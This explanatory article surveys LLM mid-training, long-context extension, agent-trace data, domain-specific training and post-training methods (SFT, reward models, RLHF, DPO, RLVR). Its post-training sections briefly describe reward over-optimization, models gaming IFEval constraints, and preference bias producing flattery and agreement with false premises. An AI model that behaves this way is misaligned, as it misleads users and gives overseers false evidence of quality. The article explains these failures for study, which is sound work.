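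General ability held up less well than the averages suggest. With the full mixture, Granite-3.3's average on six common benchmarks rose from 66.15 to 66.48, but only because its score on GSM8K, the school math test, rose by 18 points. Its average on the other five fell from 68.1 to 64.9, because it lost about 5 points each on HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test common sense, and on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to popular misconceptions. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model lost 5.5 points on the six-test average, while Llama-3.1 gained 2.5.

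The gains needed relatively little data. Training on 10.5 billion tokens of the math and code mixture raised a 3-billion-parameter Granite model's math score from 26.28 to 40.21. Tripling the tokens raised it only to 42.42 and lowered the model's code average from 9.59 to 7.62. Longer training sequences helped more. With all three subjects in the mixture, lengthening sequences from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens raised the same model's score from 27.19 to 31.82 on the 2024 AIME and from 34.34 to 38.89 on GPQA-Diamond. Lengthening them to 32,000 tokens added little.

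Runwal and colleagues also used this small model to test when mid-training should happen. They ran the same recipe from two earlier pre-training checkpoints and from the final base model, which had already been through context extension. Starting from the final base model gave 77.44 on MATH500, compared with 65.88 and 61.70 from the earlier checkpoints. However, the final base model was stronger to begin with. It scored 16.09 on the 2024 AIME before any mid-training, while the earlier checkpoints scored only about 10 after it. The researchers acknowledge this and call the finding preliminary. It supports starting from the best available checkpoint, but it doesn't show that context extension should come first.

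Starting mid-training after context extension also carries a risk. The main PRISM runs used sequences of about 8,000 tokens, which badly damaged Granite-3.3's ability to use longer texts. RULER tests this ability with artificial tasks in which a model must find or track items planted in a long text. After mid-training on math and code, the model's RULER score fell from 59.09 to 6.46 at 128,000 tokens, although it rose slightly at 8,000.

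A further 1,000 steps of training on long sequences brought the score back up to 38.41. Averaging the weights before this training, with 15% from the base model and 85% from the mid-trained one, raised the result to 42.16, still 17 points below the original. The data for the extra steps also included programming examples with long reasoning, and the code average more than doubled, to about 25.5, while GPQA-Diamond fell further.

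### Long context

A model pre-trained on short sequences usually fails on much longer ones, even if the software accepts them. Much of the difficulty comes from how the model represents token order.

To work out how much each earlier token matters, a transformer compares a list of numbers for the current token (the query) with a list for each earlier token (the key). Most open models build word order into this comparison with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. The method splits each list into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It then rotates every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the attention score before scaling is

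$$s(m,n)=\sum_i |q_i|\,|k_i|\cos\big(\phi_i+(m-n)\,\theta_i\big),\qquad \theta_i=b^{-2i/d}$$

Here qᵢ and kᵢ are the arrows for pair i (counting from zero), φᵢ is the angle between them before rotation, and d is the length of each list. The rotation speed θᵢ depends on a constant b, called the base, often 10,000. Only the difference m − n appears in the formula, so the score depends on how far apart two tokens are, not on where they are in the text. Mo and colleagues describe this property as central to many methods for extending context.

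The pairs rotate at different speeds. The first turns by one radian per token, about a sixth of a circle. With 64 numbers in each list and a base of 10,000, the slowest turns by 0.00013 radians per token and needs about 47,000 tokens to complete a circle. Fast pairs help the model distinguish neighbouring tokens, and slow ones help it measure long distances.

If training used at most 32,000 tokens, the slowest pair covered only about two thirds of a circle. At a distance of 40,000 tokens, it reaches an angle that never occurred in training, which the model has not been trained to handle. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) shows that this problem affects every pair too slow to complete a circle within the training length. *Jet-Long* (2026) describes the result as erratic attention scores and adds a second cause of failure, unrelated to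 angles. As the text grows, attention spreads over more irrelevant tokens, leaving less for the relevant ones.

Raising the base slows every pair except the first. With a base of 500,000, the slowest pair in this example turns by about 0.000003 radians per token. Over 128,000 tokens it turns 0.39 radians, well within the range it covered during the original training. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) calls this change a crucial part of context extension.

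With slower rotation, moving a token by one place may change the attention score too little for the model to distinguish adjacent positions, according to *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026). This can hurt performance on tasks such as finding the item just before or after a target. The new rotation speeds also change how much attention distant tokens receive, so developers usually continue training after raising the base.

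Long-context training needs long documents. In a web page of 2,000 tokens, no prediction can depend on something 50,000 tokens earlier, so the model gets no practice at using distant text. A long report or a large computer program contains many passages that depend on text that far back.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, measured the effect of a short phase of this kind. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the Qwen3.5 design on about 150 billion tokens, in sequences of 8,000 tokens. They then restored the weights and optimizer state and continued training on 10 billion tokens from Olmo 3's long-document mixture, in sequences of 64,000. The table gives scores at 64,000 tokens on RULER and HELMET, a broader test that includes answering questions about long documents.

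| Peak learning rate in long-context training | RULER | HELMET |
|---|---|---|
| No long-context training | 17.5 | 23.3 |
| 0.0003, the final pre-training rate | 51.9 | 37.8 |
| 0.001 | 57.0 | 39.1 |
| 0.0015 | 56.0 | 40.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the training itself, and tripling the learning rate added another 5 points on RULER. The best rate depends slightly on the test. Wang and colleagues chose 0.001 and reused it without further tuning on a model with Olmo 3's design. That model's RULER score rose from 2.7 to 36.1. In both designs, only one layer in four attends to the whole text, so the best settings may differ for a model in which every layer does.

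Besides changing the context length, training on the same 10 billion tokens raised the Qwen-style model's benchmark scores. Its score on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 26.5, close to chance, to 67.2. Its math average rose from 3.2 to 18.6, but its average on questions answered in free text rose only from 52.6 to 56.0. Part of the ARC gain probably came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, so it is again hard to separate new knowledge from learning the format.

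NVIDIA has tested the order of the phases with much longer mid-training sequences than IBM's. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) took a model pre-trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens, mid-trained it on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 256,000, and then ran the usual context extension, up to 1 million tokens. On RULER, the model scored 83.8 at 128,000 tokens and 79.7 at 256,000, compared with 81.3 and 76.6 for one that had gone straight to context extension. It had also received more training, so the comparison is not entirely even. Still, together with the PRISM results, it suggests that the length of the mid-training sequences matters more than whether mid-training comes before or after context extension.

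### Agents

Singhal and colleagues used such long sequences to prepare models to work as software agents. An agent works through a task by calling tools to open files, edit them and run tests, and then reading the results. The record of one attempt, called a trajectory or trace, can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Pre-training text contains almost none of these records, and a whole code repository rarely fits into a pre-training sequence.

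Several developers have therefore moved this material into mid-training. Kimi-Dev (2025) used about 150 billion tokens of code changes, edit histories and synthetic agent interactions. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes training on examples that pair each edit with the files a programmer would have needed to see. After SFT, its 72-billion-parameter model solved 58.5% of SWE-bench Verified, which presents real bug reports and checks each fix by running the project's tests. Kimi-Dev scored 48.6% in the same comparison. The two systems also had different post-training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of mid-training alone.

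The NVIDIA study is more informative because it gave identical SFT to models with and without mid-training. Its main experiment used Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters, and the following data:

| Data | Share | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Issues and pull requests | 40.8% | Proposed code changes, with the surrounding code and discussion |
| Repositories | 20.0% | Whole projects, with files that depend on each other placed together |
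| Pre-training replay | 20.0% | General data from the end of pre-training |
| Agent traces | 10.0% | Recorded attempts at programming, search and other tool-based tasks |
| Long-context data | 5.0% | Other long sequences |
| Edit histories | 3.0% | Changes across several files, and files followed through many revisions |
| Build and test logs | 1.2% | Output that agents have to read |

The researchers kept the share of traces small partly because too much SFT-like data can limit what later reinforcement learning achieves. They compared the models after SFT on 100 billion tokens. SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro are variants of SWE-bench, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks.

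| Benchmark | No mid-training | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7 | 64.1 | 64.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 22.6 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

On Verified and Pro, most of the gain came in the first 100 billion tokens. The multilingual score kept rising, perhaps because the natural code data covers many programming languages. The one-point change on Terminal-Bench is within the noise, since each comparison is based on a single training run.

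The traces had an effect far out of proportion to their 10% share of the data. In an earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens, mid-training without traces raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 59.7 to 60.5, and adding them brought it to 63.5. The natural data improved other skills. For example, in a short comparison, a model trained with edit histories as half its data exactly reconstructed 29.8% of files after a long series of changes, compared with 1.3% for a model trained without them. But scores like this, measured before SFT, didn't reliably predict how well the agent would work afterwards.

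A trace contains both the agent's actions and the computer's responses, so developers must choose which tokens to train on. Singhal and colleagues masked the responses, so the model could read them but their tokens didn't count toward the loss. With an earlier SFT recipe, training on the responses too lowered the SWE-bench Verified score from 37.8 to 27.5. The researchers suggest that predicting long, noisy test logs takes capacity away from learning what to do next.

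*SWE-Universe* (2026), by contrast, reports that a Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.3% to over 61% after training on a very large set of traces without any masking. Unmasked training can evidently work, but masking might have worked better, since there is no masked run for comparison.

Mid-training helped more when the model worked in an unfamiliar harness, the program an agent runs inside, which supplies its tools and instructions. In OpenHands, where the NVIDIA model already did best, 100 billion tokens of mid-training added 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. In Codex, the same training added 19 points, from 42.1 to 61.1. The traces came from more than ten harnesses, but the study doesn't test whether that variety caused the improvement.

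Results on a larger model were mixed. Nemotron 3.5 Super, with 120 billion parameters, improved from 11.7 to 15.7 on DeepSWE after 280 billion tokens of mid-training and the same SFT. But its scores fell by 1 point on SWE-bench Multilingual and 2 points on SWE-bench Pro. DeepSWE is a hard test whose tasks are written from scratch, so the model is less likely to have seen the answers in public code during training.

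Mid-training at a high learning rate also made the model worse at mathematics. Lightning used a rate of 0.00005 because lower rates gave smaller gains on agent tasks. In a 100-billion-token test, that rate lowered the model's score on 500 MATH problems from 79.7 to 61.7, despite 20% replay. At 0.00001, the score fell by less than a point. The larger model used this lower rate, and its general scores stayed within about a point of their starting values over the first 65 billion tokens. The researchers did not test whether the same tokens would have helped as much in a longer SFT phase, so the study gives good evidence that this data improves coding agents, but not that mid-training is the best place for it.

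### Specialist domains

A company that wants a model to know its field usually tries retrieval or light fine-tuning first because they are cheaper. OpenAI found that neither was enough for Harvey's legal model, and later company projects help explain why these methods fall short.

C3 AI, a business software company, has its own language for describing data and business logic, which public training text doesn't cover. Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026), in *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, tested several approaches on 97 internal programming tasks. When leading commercial models could search the documentation once, they passed 11% of the tasks, which was no measurable improvement over working without the documentation. With tools and repeated access to the platform, they passed about 60% but took around two minutes per request. C3's own 27-billion-parameter model passed 74% and took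 under a second per request.

It makes sense that retrieval failed here, because a few pages of documentation can supply a function's name, but writing working code in an unfamiliar language takes a command of many conventions at once. C3 continued pre-training an open model on its code, then applied reinforcement learning. C3 says much of the gain came from the first step, although this levelled off at a domain score of about 75%. The tests are C3's own, and the 74% reflects the whole process.

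Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal databases and owns the Reuters news agency, began with commercial models and LoRA, according to Lorica (2026) in *What I learned from companies training their own models*. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed. The models improved at the targeted tasks but got worse at others.

The company then moved to mid-training on a much larger scale. Chen, Parker and colleagues report in *Thomson* that it selected 200 billion tokens from a pool of over 19 trillion. About a third was the company's own material, such as court opinions, contracts and news, and another third was synthetic text based on that material. In one example, a model rewrote a dense court opinion as a short lesson with questions and answers. The rest was general replay data.

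Thomson's larger version was unusual in starting from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that had already been post-trained, rather than from a base model. Mid-training therefore risked undoing some of that post-training. *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption* (2025) cites earlier evidence that training on domain text can add knowledge while making a model worse at tasks set through prompts. Kardos-Nyheim (2026) explains in *How we built Thomson* that this was a serious concern for Thomson Reuters because legal work involves following instructions about format, jurisdiction and a client's preferences, and this ability tends to erode first.

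Chen and colleagues tried several gentler forms of training, including LoRA, a lower learning rate and fewer tokens. Each reduced the damage but weakened the specialist gains about as much. After post-training, none of the resulting models beat one that had skipped mid-training.

The researchers mid-trained models with four learning rates and four token budgets, then averaged the resulting weights with those from before mid-training, in a range of proportions. Every model got the same amount of post-training. The best results came from a high learning rate and a large budget, followed by an average that partly undid the change by keeping less of the mid-trained weights. These models did better than the one without mid-training on both specialist and general tests. The averaging, followed by training on long inputs, also largely restored the long-context ability that mid-training at 8,000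 tokens had damaged, as it had in IBM's experiments.

The finished Thomson model averaged 78.4 on legal tests, compared with 73.3 for the original Qwen model. Its general average rose from 73.5 to 76.7, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Mid-training accounts for only part of the gain, because these figures also reflect preference training and reinforcement learning. A case study by DatologyAI, which prepared the data, comes closer to isolating the effect of mid-training. In an earlier test on an 8-billion-parameter model, 100 billion tokens of mid-training raised results by 5% on LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks, and by 2.5% on general tests. DatologyAI sells this service and doesn't say how much of that gain the same number of ordinary tokens would have produced.

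The final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000 in computing, but the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, legal experts and earlier experiments. Few companies have that budget or trillions of tokens of their own text. Retrieval remains the better choice for information that changes often, and Thomson itself searches the company's databases when it does legal research. Lorica reports that Thomson handles 5 to 10% of the model use in CoCounsel, the company's assistant for professionals. CoCounsel uses it mainly to review large collections of contracts and still relies on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for other work.

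## Post-training with demonstrations and preferences

Mid-training can make a model much better at mathematics, code or law, but it still continues text instead of answering requests. Developers usually turn the model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers, followed by training on comparisons between answers.

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave both models a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. In translation, the two outputs begin like this:

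| GPT-3 (base model) | InstructGPT (assistant) |
|---|---|
| "Write a story about a child who wants to know everything…" | "The frog was lost and exhausted. It had only one goal…" |

GPT-3 wrote two more story prompts instead of a story. A list of writing exercises was a plausible continuation of the text, though not what the user wanted. The researchers chose this request to illustrate the difference, but they didn't pick the best or worst outputs.

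### Supervised fine-tuning

A model takes in a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A short program called the chat template joins the messages using special tokens, which the Olmo 3 developers kept out of their mid-training data. Each message usually has one of three roles: system (background instructions from the developer), user or assistant. The template ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the natural continuation is an answer. When the model finishes its answer, it produces an end marker, and the software stops generating.

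SFT uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, but developers normally mask the prompt so that only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. NVIDIA likewise masked the computer's responses in its agent traces. Without masking, if a user pastes in a 900-token article and the answer is a 100-token summary, 90% of the loss would come from predicting the article and the request. In longer conversations, developers train either on the last reply alone or on all of the assistant's replies.

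The learning rate in SFT is typically 10 to 100 times lower than in pre-training, according to *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's online RLHF Book. OLMo 2 went from a peak of 0.0003 in pre-training to 0.00001 in SFT. Olmo 3 used a higher SFT rate, 0.00005 to 0.00008, partly because its software packed several examples into each sequence. This put more useful tokens in each batch and made the gradients less noisy.

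For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers, and the SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, a set of only 10,000 human-written examples was still among the best available. Other language models now write most such examples.

Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3's reasoning model, Think, on about 2.3 million examples. The prompts came from public datasets, including real conversations with chatbots. Two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. Where possible, the researchers used programs to check the answers. For one set of Python problems, for example, they kept only solutions that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. They also applied filters like those in mid-training and removed answers that mentioned other AI developers, since a model trained on such answers may misreport who made it.

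The choice of examples largely determines which abilities improve. Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples and then added one other type at a time, up to 100,000 examples of each. Adding requests with precise constraints, such as a word limit, raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows such constraints, from 35.7 to 70.4. Adding ordinary conversations raised the IFEval score only to 48.8, but it raised the score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares chat answers, from 19.0 to 38.5.

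### Reward models

SFT gives the model answers to imitate, but it doesn't show which answers to avoid or which of two acceptable answers is better. Comparisons supply that information, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that they are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single score. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, because training a larger one could be unstable.

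Nobody tells the reward model what score an answer deserves. The Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the person's choice.

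Suppose the two answers score 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. If the person chose the first answer, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the person chose the second, the loss is −ln 0.18, or about 1.70, and training pushes the scores much harder in the other direction. A reward model's score has no meaning on its own because the loss depends only on the difference, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same result.

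In a test with five groups of contractors, the reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by people in the group left out of training. Since the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, the reward models were about as accurate as one could expect, but they still mispredicted more than a quarter of the individual choices.

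### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train the assistant. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO) and about 31,000 prompts, which needed no human answers or rankings. The objective is:

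$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The model in training gives answer y the probability π_θ(y | x), and a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model, gives it π_ref(y | x). The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty equal to a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π_θ/π_ref) over answers from the model in training. If that model is ten times as likely as the reference model to give a certain answer, and β is 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, so a reward of 2.0 counts as 1.77.

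The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers that the reward model scores accurately. The reward model learned mostly from the SFT model's answers, and its scores for very different text may be badly wrong. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning can find strange answers that score highly but that people would dislike, a problem called over-optimization of the reward model. The penalty also preserves some variety, because otherwise the model could settle on one high-scoring answer for each prompt.

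The penalty can't correct a bias in the preferences themselves. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it listed the factors involved and said there was no way to predict the result accurately, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told their contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The contractors may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference.

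Flattery can arise in the same way. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them or praise their work, agreement will raise an answer's score whether or not it is justified, and training will produce a model that flatters its users. A model can also go along with a user's mistake for other reasons. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises, and suggest collecting more examples designed to expose such errors.

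The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full-sized GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. These results reflect the tastes of a small group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, judging the kinds of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. SFT and reinforcement learning for the largest model together took less than 2% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3.

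RLHF also made the model worse than GPT-3 at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues tried a form of replay, mixing updates on pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. This reduced the declines on every affected test and raised the score on the common-sense test HellaSwag above GPT-3's, but reading and translation scores stayed below GPT-3's. Increasing the KL penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

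### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires a separate reward model and repeated sampling from the model being trained, and it can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues derived an alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), from the RLHF objective in a few steps. DPO pursues the same objective by training the model directly on the comparisons.

For any reward r, consider the following distribution over answers:

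$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It takes the reference model's probabilities and increases them for answers with higher rewards. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two distributions:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

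If we put this expression into the RLHF objective, the objective for each prompt becomes

$$\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is π*.

This doesn't yet give a practical method, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. The remaining terms contain only probabilities that language models can compute. Replacing π* with the model in training, π_θ, gives the DPO loss:

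$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference between the logarithms, multiplied by β, is then 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. For the preference probability to reach 0.82, as in the earlier example, the two logarithms would have to differ by 15. If each answer is 100 tokens long, this takes an average change of only about 8% in the probability of each token.

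Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the model ranks the rejected answer higher. Without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue. However, basic DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while RLHF keeps scoring new ones as the model changes.

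### Preferences without people

Olmo 3 uses DPO, but language models produce its comparisons. For most pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues assume that the larger model's answer is better, without judging the two answers. They used 200,000 pairs for the Think model.

This worked even though the preferred answers were no longer useful for SFT. The developers tested both uses of the same answers on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT:

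| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT model | 70.3 | 71.0 | 45.1 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the preferred answers | 64.5 | 61.0 | 40.2 | 76.0 |
| DPO on preferred and rejected answers | 72.9 | 75.7 | 48.4 | 75.2 |

More SFT damaged abilities the model already had, lowering all ten scores and reducing their average by 5.8 points. The developers suspect that the new answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from. Using the same answers in contrasting pairs for DPO instead raised the average by 2.6 points. However, DPO lowered the IFEval score even more than SFT did. Later reinforcement learning raised that score by more than DPO had lowered it.

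For the non-reasoning Instruct model, Ettinger and colleagues added pairs of answers that GPT-4.1 had judged. In their first attempt, they used a better judge, and better models wrote the answers, but the results were worse than with the older OLMo 2 data. They think this was because nearly all the answers were good, so the preferred and rejected ones hardly differed. They fixed the problem by always including answers from weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected one.

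Model judges also tend to prefer longer answers, and larger models tend to write them. A model trained on such pairs learns to be wordy as well as helpful. For chat prompts and conversations with several turns, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered math scores at first, but the more concise model did better after reinforcement learning. Too much preference training also made the models worse, and the best amount varied by task, so the developers tuned the number of pairs.

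Other developers have moved further from the InstructGPT recipe. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation between Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3, traces the changes. Meta's Llama 2 used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For Llama 3, Meta used the reward model only to select good answers, then applied SFT and DPO, and ran this process for six rounds. After DeepSeek R1 in 2025, DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes, and developers instead incorporated preferences into the reward for reinforcement learning. The table compares the main parts of InstructGPT, Olmo 3 and the newer recipes, as far as their developers have described them.

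| InstructGPT, 2022 | Olmo 3, 2025 | Leading recipes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on human-written answers | Kept, but models write most answers | Kept, often to prepare for reinforcement learning, with little human writing |
| Human comparisons | Replaced by pairs from strong and weak models, plus GPT-4.1 judgments | Probably some human comparisons, with a larger share from models |
| Separate reward model | Dropped in favour of DPO; a language model scores chat answers during reinforcement learning | Still in use, but no longer the main target |
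| KL penalty | Built into DPO, dropped from reinforcement learning | Dropped by several developers |
| PPO on reward-model scores | A different algorithm, with mostly automatic checks | Large-scale reinforcement learning, often followed by distillation from specialist models |

Ettinger and colleagues report that removing the KL penalty from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning didn't cause over-optimization or instability. Most of Olmo 3's rewards came from tests that run a program or check a mathematical answer, which are much harder to exploit than a learned score, so the result doesn't show that the penalty was unnecessary in 2022.

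Training on a single type of task did lead to over-optimization. As the model got better at IFEval, its AlpacaEval score fell, because it could satisfy the constraints with answers that were otherwise poor. Mixing in chat prompts scored by a language model largely prevented this. Model graders are now common where answers can't be checked automatically, and Lambert lists them as one reason reinforcement learning uses so much computing. They are cheaper than people, but their biases can enter the model, just as the contractors' liking for hedged answers did.

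### How much the base model already knows

InstructGPT could follow instructions in French even though more than 96% of its post-training data was in English, evidently because it drew on what GPT-3 had learned in pre-training. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes a stronger claim, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

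If this is true, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning, and named the result LIMA. They took 750 of the examples from online forums, mainly Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or adapted the other 250. Human raters then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. The raters judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

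This shows that a few good examples can produce a convincing assistant, but not that they bring out all of a model's abilities, because people comparing two fluent answers may reward style more than accuracy. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested this by comparing models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of one task, such as school math problems. The task-specific models got far more answers right. Yet when GPT-4o judged the math answers using LIMA's instructions, it preferred the LIMA-style model's answers, even though many of them were wrong.

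In the RLHF Book, Lambert makes a similar objection. He agrees that the base model determines most of a model's potential and that post-training draws it out, but he rejects the idea that this is a small or superficial job. For example, a new round of post-training raised the average score of the Allen Institute's OLMoE model on common benchmarks from 35 to 48, with little or no change to its pre-training.

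Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measurable quantity. They ask how long a program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use the model's weights:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

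T is the task, δ the required score, θ the weights and P the program. The program can contain a prompt, a small set of added weights or compressed training examples, all of which count toward its length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. For some of these tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Getting the best results from a base model typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes, but after post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. By comparison, LIMA's entire training set is roughly 3 megabytes of text.

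These lengths are upper limits, because no method can guarantee finding the shortest program. They also don't include the computation needed to find a program, which may be large even when the program is short. Even so, the results support a middle position in which the base model already contains most of what these tasks require, but much of it is hard to reach until post-training makes it easy to use.

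Post-training can also make information harder to use. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds that the hypothesis holds for models' internal representations of a text. But in some models, including Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 Think, less of this information was available after post-training than before it at the point where the model answers.

Olmo 3's preference training is harder to explain as a change of style. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, DPO raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 12.7 to 35.2. DPO could have produced this gain by making rare successes more common, so Ettinger and colleagues also compared the share of problems the 7-billion-parameter Think model solved within k attempts (pass@k) before and after DPO. The DPO model still led the SFT model at 32 attempts, the most they tried. They conclude that DPO extended what the model could solve, but the SFT model might catch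 up after several hundred attempts.

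## Post-training with reinforcement learning and distillation

Preference training made Olmo 3 better at competition mathematics, although a larger model had written most of the preferred answers and nobody had checked that they were right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check the model's answers. According to Interconnects, the acronym comes from the November 2024 paper on Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's post-training recipe before Olmo 3.

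### The training loop

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides an RLVR system into three parts. The generator runs the current model on a prompt several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. The environment checks each rollout and returns a reward. For a programming task, it runs the model's code in a sandbox (a sealed-off container) and counts how many tests pass. The trainer uses the rollouts and rewards to adjust the model's weights, then sends the new weights to the generator for the next round. The dataset contains only prompts, so the model can learn from a problem without a worked solution, provided a program can recognize a correct one.

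A raw reward is hard to interpret, because a success means little on an easy problem and a lot on a hard one. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, usually handles this by training a second model to predict how much reward to expect. Most open models now use some version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

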